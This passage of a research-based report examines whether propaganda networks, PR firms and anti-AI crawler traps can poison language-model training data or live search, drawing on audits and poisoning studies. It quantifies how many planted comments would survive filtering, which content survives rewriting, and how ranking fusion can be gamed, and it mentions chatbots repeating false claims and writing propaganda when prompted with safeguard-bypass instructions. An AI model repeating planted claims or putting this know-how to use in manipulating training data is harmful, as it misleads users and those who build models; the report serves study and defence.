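Work on general damage to a model supports the idea that dilution helps when clean and poisoned text affect the same predictions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text with no trigger in mind and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed:

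Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are fitted constants that changed with model size and training length. Under this law, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less damage as the corpus grows, at a rate that depends on a. In one version of Halder and colleagues' simplified mathematical model, a is 0.5 when data is limited relative to the model's size and 1 when it is plentiful, so a tenfold dilution would cut the damage by about two-thirds in the first case and nine-tenths in the second. They studied overall quality at higher doses than backdoor researchers use, so the law can't be used to predict how one belief would respond.

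There are two good replies to the objection. First, an attacker can pick the question. Millions of pages discuss vaccines, but perhaps only a few dozen address a particular false claim about one ingredient, and the planted pages compete mainly with those. A newly invented claim has no competing pages when it is first published. Second, coverage doesn't grow evenly with the corpus. A developer who collects ten times as much text doesn't find ten times as many reviews of a discontinued printer, so the number of planted pages required for an obscure subject might stay nearly constant. This is plausible, but it rests on reasoning, not on an experiment.

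Souly and colleagues' point that larger models learn from fewer examples is a weaker reply, because those models also learn more from the honest pages. The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were much more vulnerable to a backdoor. Graf and colleagues planted product preferences, setting the amount of poisoned text as a share of the training data, and found that larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning.

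Competition between honest and planted pages could also help the attacker if the honest pages are few and the planted ones appear on many sites. Carlini and colleagues suggested that developers might trust only what many different websites repeat, which would require an attacker to control many sites. This could be an obstacle on a widely covered subject. But for the obscure printer, this rule would remove the only honest review before it removed a claim that one of Manach's French publishers had posted on a few hundred of his own news sites.

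## Sites published for AI systems to read, 2024–2026

In the poisoning experiments, researchers planted text in the corpus themselves. On the open web, some publishers now seem to write mainly for machines, hoping that chatbots will repeat what they publish. Propagandists want to spread political claims this way, and companies want to sell products. Such pages clearly reach chatbots through live search. There is much less evidence that they have changed what a model learned in training.

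### The Pravda network

Pravda ("truth" in Russian) is a network of sites that republish pro-Kremlin news in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The operators use software to copy and translate articles from state media such as RT and TASS and posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, and write nothing of their own.

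The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation. The project counted 97 sites on 182 domains and subdomains and picked ten sites at random. Over 48 hours in January or early February 2025, these published an average of 213.4 articles each, ranging from 3 on the site for Guinea-Bissau to 1,112 on the Serbian-language site. Multiplying the average by the number of sites gave 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or more than 3.6 million a year.

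The multiplication is slightly off, since 213.4 × 97 is about 20,700, but the small sample is a much bigger problem. Over half of the sampled articles came from the Serbian site, and without it the same method gives about two million a year. The sample also missed the site for the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The American Sunlight Project therefore thinks its estimate is too low. The 3.6 million figure is a yearly rate based on a few days in early 2025, not a count of what the network published in 2024.

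Hardly anyone reads the sites. The U.S. site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. RT's site, by comparison, has an estimated 14.4 million visitors a month. At its January rate, the U.S. site would publish more than 50 articles for every visit. The network's 67 Telegram channels had a median of eight subscribers, and its 12 working accounts on X all followed one another.

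### Why researchers suspected a machine audience

The American Sunlight Project proposed that the operators were publishing for automated systems, and introduced the term "LLM grooming" for the practice. It gave several reasons:

- **The sites are hard for people to use.** They have no search function, scrolling often fails, and pictures overlap the text.
- **The operators do not seem to be seeking readers.** Other Russian operations have paid a lot for an audience, while this network has made no visible effort to gain one.
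- **The sites use search-engine optimisation.** Viginum had already found techniques for attracting search engines' crawlers.
- **The timing fits.** The project dates the network's creation to February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The timing is the weakest evidence that the Pravda network was built for AI systems to read. NewsGuard dates the network's launch to April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traces related sites back to 2014. The operators were copying Kremlin news in bulk long before chatbots gave them a new reason to do so.

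Poor design and low traffic also have more ordinary explanations. A contractor paid by the article would have little reason to fix the scrolling. The American Sunlight Project itself suggests two other motives that could coexist with grooming. The operators may want to saturate the web so that other sites quote them, or to make people see the same claim in several places, since repetition makes a claim seem more believable.

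The clearest statement of such an aim came from John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who lives in Moscow and is part of a different operation. He told a meeting there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI." He complained that existing models had learned from Western media, so he evidently meant to influence training as well as search.

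Dougan's fake local newspapers belong to an operation known as Storm-1516 or CopyCop. Euromaidan Press' *Putin’s trolls return with AI-powered media fakes* reports that the operation launched more than 200 new sites in 2025, and the security company Recorded Future (2025) says it began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. According to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*, Ukrainian intelligence believes a unit of Russian military intelligence paid for the operation's servers and AI tools.

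Sites in the Pravda family have republished CopyCop's material, so at least one source of their content hoped to influence AI. This doesn't show that Pravda's operators share that aim. Storm-1516 also makes staged videos and sites that imitate local newspapers, which suggests that it wants human readers too.

### Two audits of the same chatbots

The claim that Pravda had succeeded rests mostly on NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Analysts tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network, using a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" request meant to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it, and the rest took no position.

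Seven weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test and got a very different result, which they reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They entered each of 13 prompts by hand on ordinary chatbot websites, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 |
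| Prompts | 45 (15 claims in three styles) | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda | 12% (56) | 8% (34) |

Part of the gap comes from the prompts. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malign requests, so a chatbot that obeyed all of them and refuted everything else would have scored 33.3%. The headline figure therefore probably reflects, in part, the chatbots' willingness to write propaganda on request, which would exist without Pravda. Chatbots also failed on other prompts, and six of the ten accepted the false premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although the app had never been available in Ukraine.

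Different definitions explain some of the remaining gap. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it reported a claim and urged caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts. NewsGuard did not say which chatbot gave which results either, so outsiders can't check whether a few weak products raised the average.

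Three of the later study's 13 prompts covered claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, which lowered the average. Its 416 answers also contain far less information than answers to 416 different questions would, because the answers of every chatbot except Gemini to a repeated prompt differed in only 3% to 4% of cases. A different set of 13 prompts could have given a noticeably different rate.

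The two audits agree better on how often chatbots linked to Pravda, at 12% and 8%. At least 95 of the 151 answers that NewsGuard classed as misinformation had no such link, nor did 17 of the 21 false answers that Alyukov and colleagues recorded. Two of the chatbots NewsGuard tested never cite sources, which explains some of the missing links. In other cases, the chatbot may have drawn on RT or another outlet that carried the same story, or accepted a false premise in the question. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 false answers in the later study, but nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot.

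### Grooming or a gap in the coverage

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda because of "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable material. Their evidence is the kind of question that produced the links:

| Prompts | Answers | Answers that linked to Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five on details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

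The researchers reason that if the network had groomed the models, links to it would appear in answers to all kinds of prompts. Instead, the links appeared where nothing better was available. To see one, an ordinary user would have to ask a very specific question about a neglected subject, and the chatbot would have to fail to treat the source as unreliable.

The pattern is real, but it doesn't separate successful grooming from an accidental gap as cleanly as suggested. A publisher who floods the web should have the most effect where there is least competition, regardless of intent. The crude formula from the poisoning experiments, P/(P + H), where P is the number of planted pages and H the number of honest ones, gives the planted pages nearly all the weight when H is close to zero. Both explanations would therefore produce much the same result in this test.

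The researchers reply that a network trying to exploit gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects, while Pravda translates everything from its sources, whether or not Western media covered it. This is a fair argument about what the operators intended, but an operator who publishes everything will still fill some gaps without looking for them. Somebody with a clearer plan could also choose gaps deliberately.

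Alyukov and colleagues make a stronger case when they warn against exaggeration. Russian propaganda agencies often overstate their influence to justify their budgets, and a headline about a third of all answers helps them do so. Alyukov and colleagues also found that chatbots that cite Pravda usually express doubt about it. Of the 30 answers that cited the network without supporting a false claim, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation. The other third described "conflicting reports", which presents a fabricated story as one side of a dispute.

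### What neither audit tested

Both audits used chatbots that search the web, and neither separated what a chatbot found online from what its model had learned in training. In some cases the dates show which source the chatbot used. When NewsGuard asked whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit two weeks later, on 6 March, so the chatbot must have found the article through live search.

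NewsGuard worded the start of its report carefully, saying that Pravda was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) changed this to training data in its headline, although it quoted the original phrase further down. NewsGuard also encouraged the confusion by later describing LLM grooming as saturating training data with disinformation.

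A search provider can block many of the Pravda network's sites with one rule, because they are subdomains of a single address, news-pravda.com. The operators could then move, as they have before, but they would lose whatever standing the old address had gained. NewsGuard argues that blocking the network is hopeless because it keeps adding domains and copies its stories from elsewhere, which is partly true for live search.

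To test for training effects, researchers would have to question a model with its search turned off. Even then, a false answer might come from RT, from a forum, or from the model's tendency to agree with the question. A model's ability to reproduce specific passages from a site would be stronger evidence, as would a comparison of two models that differed only in whether their training text included that site.

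### Pravda on Wikipedia

Pravda's claims could also enter a corpus through sites that developers value more than Pravda's own. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian-language pages had 922 of the links, Ukrainian 580 and English 133.

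A link in a footnote adds only a web address to the training text, so the risk lies in the sentence that the footnote supports. Many of those sentences are probably harmless. For instance, Ukrainian editors used the sites to document Russian military losses, and most of the links led to crimea-news.com, an older regional site that may have looked like an ordinary news outlet. DFRLab treats the pattern as a sign of strategic use, but editors who found the pages in a search and didn't check who ran them would have produced much the same pattern. The investigation did not examine whether the claims supported by the links were false.

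Some links to the network come from people warning others about it. The same investigation found 153 Community Notes (corrections that users attach to posts on X) that cited Pravda domains, mostly to expose false claims. Harmonic centrality, the link score that guides Common Crawl's crawler, does not distinguish links that warn about a site from links that endorse it.

### DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl

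In April 2026 DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported a more direct investigation of the training route. The researchers searched Common Crawl for pages from known propaganda operations, then tested whether Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base could reproduce them.

A base model has gone through pretraining but not the fine-tuning that makes a chatbot, so it continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of an article and compared its continuation with the original. A long, exact match is strong evidence that the model trained on the text. Even a model that guessed each word correctly half the time would get 100 in a row right less than once in 10^30 attempts.

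| Material | In Common Crawl | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda pages | 37 in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | No fair test, as most are newer than the model's training data |
| "Reliable Russian News", a Doppelgänger site | Nearly 10,000 pages during 2023 | Nothing |
| Articles on Glassbridge sites | Pages stored without their text | Nothing |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Stored with their text | One release almost word for word, and some companies' phone numbers and addresses |
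| An RT article of January 2023 about US "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 copies during 2023 | Almost word for word |

Common Crawl archived few pages from the English Pravda site until November 2024, although the site's robots.txt file leads crawlers to a sitemap, a list of the site's pages. The number of archived pages then grew. DFRLab thinks the crawler had begun to treat the domain as more valuable. Links from Wikipedia and elsewhere could have contributed, but the researchers did not test this. The number of pages on the sitemap grew much faster than the number in the archive, so the crawler was still leaving most of them out.

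The Pravda network's forty thousand archived English pages are a small number for changing how a model answers questions on a well-known subject. If each page repeated one of the 207 false claims that NewsGuard counted from the network, each claim would have about 190 pages, before any filtering or deduplication. The pages also cover ordinary news, so a typical claim would have fewer, though a favourite one could have many more. By comparison, the vaccine experiment at NYU Langone had a modest effect with about 2,000 articles on its subject in a corpus of only 100 billion tokens.

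Deduplication would reduce the number further, because the network's sites often carry the same article verbatim. It would not remove translations, so one story in 40 languages could survive as 40 documents. DFRLab expects the effect to be clearest outside English, where the pages compete with less text. That expectation is reasonable, but DFRLab's prediction that the pages will "almost certainly" skew future models goes beyond its evidence. DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can poison a model, but that finding was about making models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, not shifting their opinions about Ukraine.

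The number of archived pages is a poor guide to their effect on a model, as the result for Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation best known for imitating the websites of real newspapers, shows. Its "Reliable Russian News" site had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive before the model's cutoff in December 2023, yet the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. They conclude that Meta's filters may exclude pages that Common Crawl has stored.

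A successful reproduction is much stronger evidence about a model's training data than a failed one, because language models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data and learn from many documents they can't recite. A model that fails to reproduce these pages may not have trained on them, or it may have trained on thousands of them and kept only a slight preference for their claims, which this method would miss.

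Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under other names. Their sites load each article with a script that Common Crawl's crawler does not run, and DFRLab found no article text in the several stored pages it checked. The owners could make the text available to the crawler by changing a template, so this gives training data no lasting protection.

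The same sites also host paid press releases as plain text, and the text of one did reach Meta's training data. The model almost exactly completed a March 2023 release from China's state broadcaster CGTN promoting a documentary about the Iraq War. Companies distribute press releases to many sites at once, and PR Newswire had carried this one, so the model may have learned it somewhere other than Glassbridge.

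The same doubt applies to the RT article. DFRLab attributes the model's near-perfect recall of it to the 17 archived copies, but developers usually remove repeated copies of a page, and other sites may have republished a popular story. The audit's most successful example of propaganda came from RT, an ordinary state news site that, unlike Pravda, many people read and share.

DFRLab acknowledges that a page in Common Crawl may never reach a given model, that the model it tested was about two generations behind the leading ones, and that nobody can reconstruct a model's training data precisely from its output. DFRLab also chose the example articles, so the audit doesn't show how often the model would reproduce text from a random sample of RT or Glassbridge articles.

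### Chinese state media in training corpora

The best evidence that a government's publishing has affected models through training comes from text written mainly for people. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) combines six studies of this effect. It begins with a search for passages from Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public corpus built from five collections of crawled text.

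They compared documents by their overlapping five-word runs, much as deduplication does, but used the cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of times run i occurs in the two documents. The result is 0 if the documents share no runs and 1 if they contain the same runs in the same proportions. The researchers counted a result of 0.2 or above as a match. Two 400-word articles that each have 396 different runs would match if they shared 80 of them, which a single copied passage of 84 words would provide. A match is therefore often a page that reprints or quotes official text, and not necessarily a state newspaper's own page.

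By this measure, 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX matched (3.1 million of 189.5 million). *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a companion page by the same team, gives the rates by subject and source. Up to 24% of documents that mention the Communist Party's plenums (periodic leadership meetings) matched. The matching documents make up about 41 times as much of the corpus as Chinese Wikipedia does. In mC4, one of the five collections, 2.1% of documents matched, close to the share of gambling and pornography spam in its Chinese text.

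The text also reaches Common Crawl's raw archive easily. Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship, summarises a 2025 study that searched the archive for 326 Chinese government and state-media domains and found content from 325.

Waight and colleagues then tested whether such text changes a model by further pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. If the extra training had no effect, the figure would be around 50%. The change also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to that of Chinese.

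The material changed the model's weights, and the effect didn't depend on a trigger phrase or live search. But the researchers added the material after the original pretraining, when the model was training on little else. A developer would mix the same 6,400 documents into billions of others. The experiment shows which way state media pushes a model, but not how much of it would be needed to have the same effect in a full training run.

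For commercial models the evidence is less direct. Given the first half of distinctive state-media phrases, these models produced the second half 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they did for ordinary web text. Nine people compared answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which language each answer came from, and rated the Chinese one as more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free.

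Chinese-language text differs from English text in other ways that could produce the same gap. Censorship removes criticism as well as adding praise, and people who live under it write cautiously. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the international comparison shows only a correlation, and they use the pretraining experiment to support the causal claim. Together the studies make a training effect likely, but they don't measure how much of the gap comes from state media and how much from the lack of other material.

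Chinese officials may not have intended to influence language models. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) quotes co-author Brandon Stewart as saying that efforts to control the media can influence models "sometimes unintentionally". A censor who controls most of the text on a subject can do so without thinking about language models. Unlike a foreign operator such as Pravda, the Chinese state has thousands of outlets and can keep opposing text off domestic sites.

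### Companies that sell places in AI answers

Commercial publishers have a more modest aim. They want chatbots to name their clients when people ask for recommendations. Search-optimisation firms have begun to sell this service, often called "generative engine optimisation". Much of the work is ordinary marketing, such as writing clear product pages, but attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in Google Search count as spam under Google's current policy.

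In *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, Burns (2026) describes search optimisers' interest in training data. Burns works for Common Crawl and also in search optimisation at the software company Intuit, so he knows the subject well and has a stake in it. Common Crawl publishes link scores for between 94 million and 163 million domains every month. Metehan Yesilyurt, a search consultant, built a free tool for looking up the scores of the top 10 million domains, following them over time, and comparing up to ten competitors.

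The tool is based on the reasoning that the crawler visits sites with higher harmonic centrality more often, so more of their pages enter the archive and then the models' training data. A company would therefore pay for links from sites near the centre of the web, because those links raise its score most.

The first two steps match Common Crawl's description of how it works. The third is doubtful because deduplication removes most repeated copies of the same page, so a higher score helps only if it brings in pages the archive would otherwise lack. Nobody has shown that a larger place in the corpus leads to more recommendations, which is the last step and the one a client cares about. Burns lists representation in training data only as a "possible contributor" to how often chatbots cite a site, and calls performance in live search a "confirmed factor".

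Brie Moreau, of the agency White Light Digital Marketing, analysed more than two million citations in AI answers, and the results support the idea that search rankings affect which pages are cited. Pages in first place on Google had a 46% to 48% chance of being cited, those in second place about 37%, and those in tenth place 19% to 20%. The results are preliminary, and they can't show that a higher rank causes citations, since Google and a chatbot might both favour the same well-written page.

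Burns also explains why a firm might want to rank for many searches at once. ChatGPT's web mode splits a question into several searches and merges the results with a method called reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each page as:

score = Σ 1/(k + r)

A page's score is the sum of 1/(k + r) over the searches in which it appears, where r is its position in each search and k is a constant, commonly 60. A page that comes first in one search and is missing from three others scores 1/61, or 0.016. A page that comes tenth in all four scores 4/70, or 0.057, more than three times as much. Publishers can therefore benefit from covering every version of a question moderately well, which gives them a reason to revive something like the doorway pages of the 1990s. One long page could serve the same purpose, though, and would be easier to defend if Google objected.

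Articles that compare products in a list made up 32.5% of the citations in Moreau's data, and shops' own pages made up only 4.73%. Burns takes this as a sign that language models prefer such lists. The difference may only reflect the questions asked, since people who ask for the best printer will get pages about the best printers. Even so, a printer maker could use these figures to decide what to publish or pay someone else to publish.

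A firm could test whether it can influence training by publishing an invented but harmless detail about a product on a few hundred pages, waiting for a model with a later training cutoff, and asking about the detail with search switched off. Its client would have to wait months or years for the result and could not tell which pages had produced it. Search results change within days, and the firm can show them to the client at the end of the month, so it has little commercial reason to run the test.

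## How many planted pages reach a training corpus: the 2026 measurements

The invented example assumed that 1.8% of planted pages reach a corpus. In 2026 two research teams measured real rates. One estimated how often a comment posted under somebody else's article would reach a corpus. The other searched public archives for junk that opponents of AI had already put online for crawlers to find. Neither team published any false text of its own.

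### Comments under other people's articles

The nofollow tag, introduced in 2005, did not change the text of comments. Graf and colleagues estimated how often that text would reach a corpus by measuring each of the three factors in their formula.

| Factor | What the team measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P(injectable) | Share of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl crawl that had comments | 3.4% |
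| P(captured) | Share of planted comments that remained after text extraction | 71.9% |
| P(not filtered) | Share of the extracted pages that passed Dolma 3's filters | 5.5% |

For the second and third factors, the team replaced the real comments in stored copies of the pages with its own questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. It then ran the pages through the extraction tool and filters that Dolma 3's developers had released. Multiplying the results gives:

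P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Graf and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it is small next to the other uncertainties.

Most of the loss happened in the filters, and the planted text caused little of it. Rules on length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages. The English-language check passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. When the team left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed all three filters, not much more than the 5.5% with planted text.

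The filters score a whole page, so a short comment gets through or fails with the article above it. A page with a test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored almost 300 times the quality cutoff for its topic. For the same reason, an attacker can do little to improve a comment's odds of getting through. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, and survival did not rise significantly.

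### From a probability to a number of comments

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try about 186,000 pages (250/0.0013445). Graf and colleagues estimate between 100,000 and a million, and think automated commenting could reach that many.

That number includes pages with no comment section, which an attacker's software would skip. If it posted only on pages with comment sections, it would need 250/(0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 comments. This figure is more worrying than the paper's own, but it assumes that the crawler returns before a moderator deletes any of the comments, which the study did not test.

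Many sites would also block the comment. In a larger sample from the same crawl, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with a comment system, or 23%, let people post without an account. As Graf and colleagues acknowledge, some of those sites probably run spam filters that don't show up in a stored page.

The target of 250 may also be too low for comments. The poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, matching the 420,000 tokens in 250 such documents would take 8,400 surviving comments, which would require posting about 212,000.

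Those documents also contained gibberish, whereas the planted comments were fluent. The difference matters most when a developer has a language model rewrite web pages as cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison from the 2024 experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues. Rewriting left the gibberish attack intact in 1.2% of documents and the trigger phrase for harmful answers in 6.7%. Claims that one product is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore removes most backdoors of the kind covered by the 250-document result but keeps most product claims, for which nobody has found such a threshold.

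Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. The comparison assumes a comment on every page that has a comment section, which would be about 100 million comments in a crawl of three billion pages.

### Advertisements stay out of the text

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements doesn't get text into Common Crawl, though it would be an easier way to put text on thousands of other people's sites because advertising networks place the advertisements automatically. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. Of these slots, 92.9% were empty, and none contained a text advertisement. Advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler does not do.

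Some AI companies' crawlers may run the code, so the team also opened 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most of the ad slots then filled, but 75.9% held a separate frame whose contents the browser keeps apart from the page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser. Two-thirds of that text was Google's own list of suggested topics, and the rest was stray program code.

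The test excluded sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own text. These articles can reach a model, as DFRLab showed when Llama 3.1 reproduced a Chinese broadcaster's press release almost word for word. Someone paying for a place in training data would do better to buy an article than a banner ad, much as the clients of link brokers did.

### What the planted comments did to a model

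Planted pages that reach the corpus matter only if they change the model trained on it. Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text from Dolma 3 with poison mixed in. The poison favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with biased answers, put 40 into the training text and kept 20 for testing. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to the biased answer than to the same answer with the names swapped, so an unbiased model scores about 50%.

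The table gives the rise in that score, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.1% poison, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

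Before fine-tuning, the largest model's preference moved by 19 points at the highest dose and by 11 at a hundredth of that dose. Fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data removed nearly all of this shift in the two largest models. In the largest, 2.6 points remained at the highest dose, equal to one or two of the 60 test questions. The lower doses left about as much (2.3 and 3.3 points), so the remainder could be noise. When the poison looked most like ordinary prose, with no labels marking question and answer, no effect remained in the largest model.

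This conflicts with the 2024 experiments, in which planted preferences outlasted fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different poison, fine-tuning data and numbers of comparisons, and nobody has tested one team's method on the other's models. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference. If that trend continues, a commercial model would keep very little, but the evidence is weak because they tested only five models, all much smaller than commercial ones.

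### Share or amount, for beliefs

Graf and colleagues set the poison as a share of the text, but their results also allow a rough test of whether the share or the amount matters for beliefs. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the smallest model had a corpus of 2.6 billion tokens and the largest had 52 billion. Some runs therefore had nearly the same number of poisoned tokens in corpora of very different sizes.

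| Poisoned tokens | Rise in the smaller corpus | Rise in the larger corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 and 284,000 | 9.5 (2.6 billion tokens) | 11.1 (28.4 billion tokens) |
| 600,000 and 520,000 | 16.0 (6 billion) | 11.2 (52 billion) |
| 2.6 and 2.8 million | 18.6 (2.6 billion) | 17.6 (28.4 billion) |
| 6 and 5.2 million | 20.1 (6 billion) | 18.7 (52 billion) |

The larger corpora were nine to eleven times as big as the smaller ones and presumably had about that much more honest text about Boeing and Renault. If a model repeated claims in proportion to how often they appeared in its training data, the effect should have shrunk severalfold, but the biggest drop was 30%, and in one case the effect grew. For these brands, before fine-tuning, the amount of poison seems to have mattered much more than its share of the corpus.

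The comparison has three limitations. The larger corpora were used to train larger models, which learn more from each example, so it can't separate the effect of corpus size from that of model size. Every model levelled off at about 20 points, so the last two rows would look alike whatever the cause. The test questions also closely resembled the planted ones.

An attacker using comments would have to post far more of them if the number of poisoned tokens needed grows with the corpus. If about 284,000 poisoned tokens are enough regardless of corpus size, the attacker needs roughly 5,700 surviving comments, which means posting about 140,000. If the attacker needs 0.001% of Dolma 3's six trillion tokens, that means posting 30 million comments about a single product. In either case, fine-tuning might undo most of the effect.

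The poison in these runs was also very repetitive. It made up 0.1% of 52 billion tokens, so each of the 40 texts appeared about 26,000 times. The anti-spam tools that blogs already use would easily catch someone who posted the same comment on 26,000 sites.

### Crawler traps and a poisoning service

Simulations can't show whether planted text gets into real archives, but some website owners who object to AI companies taking their text have been testing this without meaning to help researchers. Some install crawler traps, programs that waste the time of an AI company's crawler by serving it an endless maze of generated pages. Others forward crawlers to Poison Fountain, a service that returns text and code with deliberate errors.

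Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 173 web addresses from Reddit discussions of such tools and kept the eight that people said were serving generated text to the public. They then searched for each address in Common Crawl's six crawls from January to June 2026 and checked the stored pages.

| Source | Copies stored | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
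| Nepenthes, a crawler trap | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made trap | 179 | 55 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The total excludes the largest source, two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, another trap. Common Crawl had stored 4,353 generated documents from them, but the researchers left them out because nobody had disclosed the sites on Reddit.

Even with them, about 4,900 documents is very few for programs built to generate endless pages. When the researchers crawled their own copy of Iocaine, each request turned up more than four new addresses on average, and after 1,500 requests another 5,053 addresses were left to crawl. Yet Common Crawl collected only 511 pages from the Nepenthes maze in half a year, much as it left out most of the English Pravda site.

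On a single site, the crawler's limits determine how many pages it captures, so doubling the number of pages would double the cost without doubling the captures. The cost formula *c* × *n*/*p* misses this because it treats *p* as fixed however many pages somebody publishes. Spreading the pages over many domains avoids the limit on each one, but every new domain needs its own links before the crawler will crawl many of its pages.

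All three sources that reached the archive belonged to the tools' developers. The one independent installation of Poison Fountain on the list had no record in Common Crawl, so the study provides no evidence that ordinary site owners who installed these tools got anything into the archive.

### One page in FineWeb

The same study reports the only confirmed case of a page from a deliberate crawler trap passing from a live site into a released corpus. FineWeb, Hugging Face's public corpus, draws on Common Crawl up to June 2025. Nepenthes was the only trap with pages in the archive by then, 53 of them in four crawls. Two of those crawls had stored 36 of the pages, and Zhang and colleagues searched for them in the more than 443 million FineWeb documents drawn from the same two crawls.

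They found one page, which was nonsense that a simple word-prediction program had assembled from real sentences, including the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch". FineWeb's language filter had classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. The page's time stamp matched that of Common Crawl's copy to the second, so it came from that capture.

One in 36 is 2.8%, close to the 3.0% of archived maze pages that passed the researchers' own reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline in a separate test. The agreement is reassuring, but one page is too few to establish a rate, because a true rate of 1% or 10% could easily have produced the same result.

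### What the filters measure

Zhang and colleagues also compared the output of these tools with ordinary web pages. They rebuilt the pipelines behind FineWeb, C4 and DCLM and ran about 2,000 documents of most kinds through each.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Poison Fountain's prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
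| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

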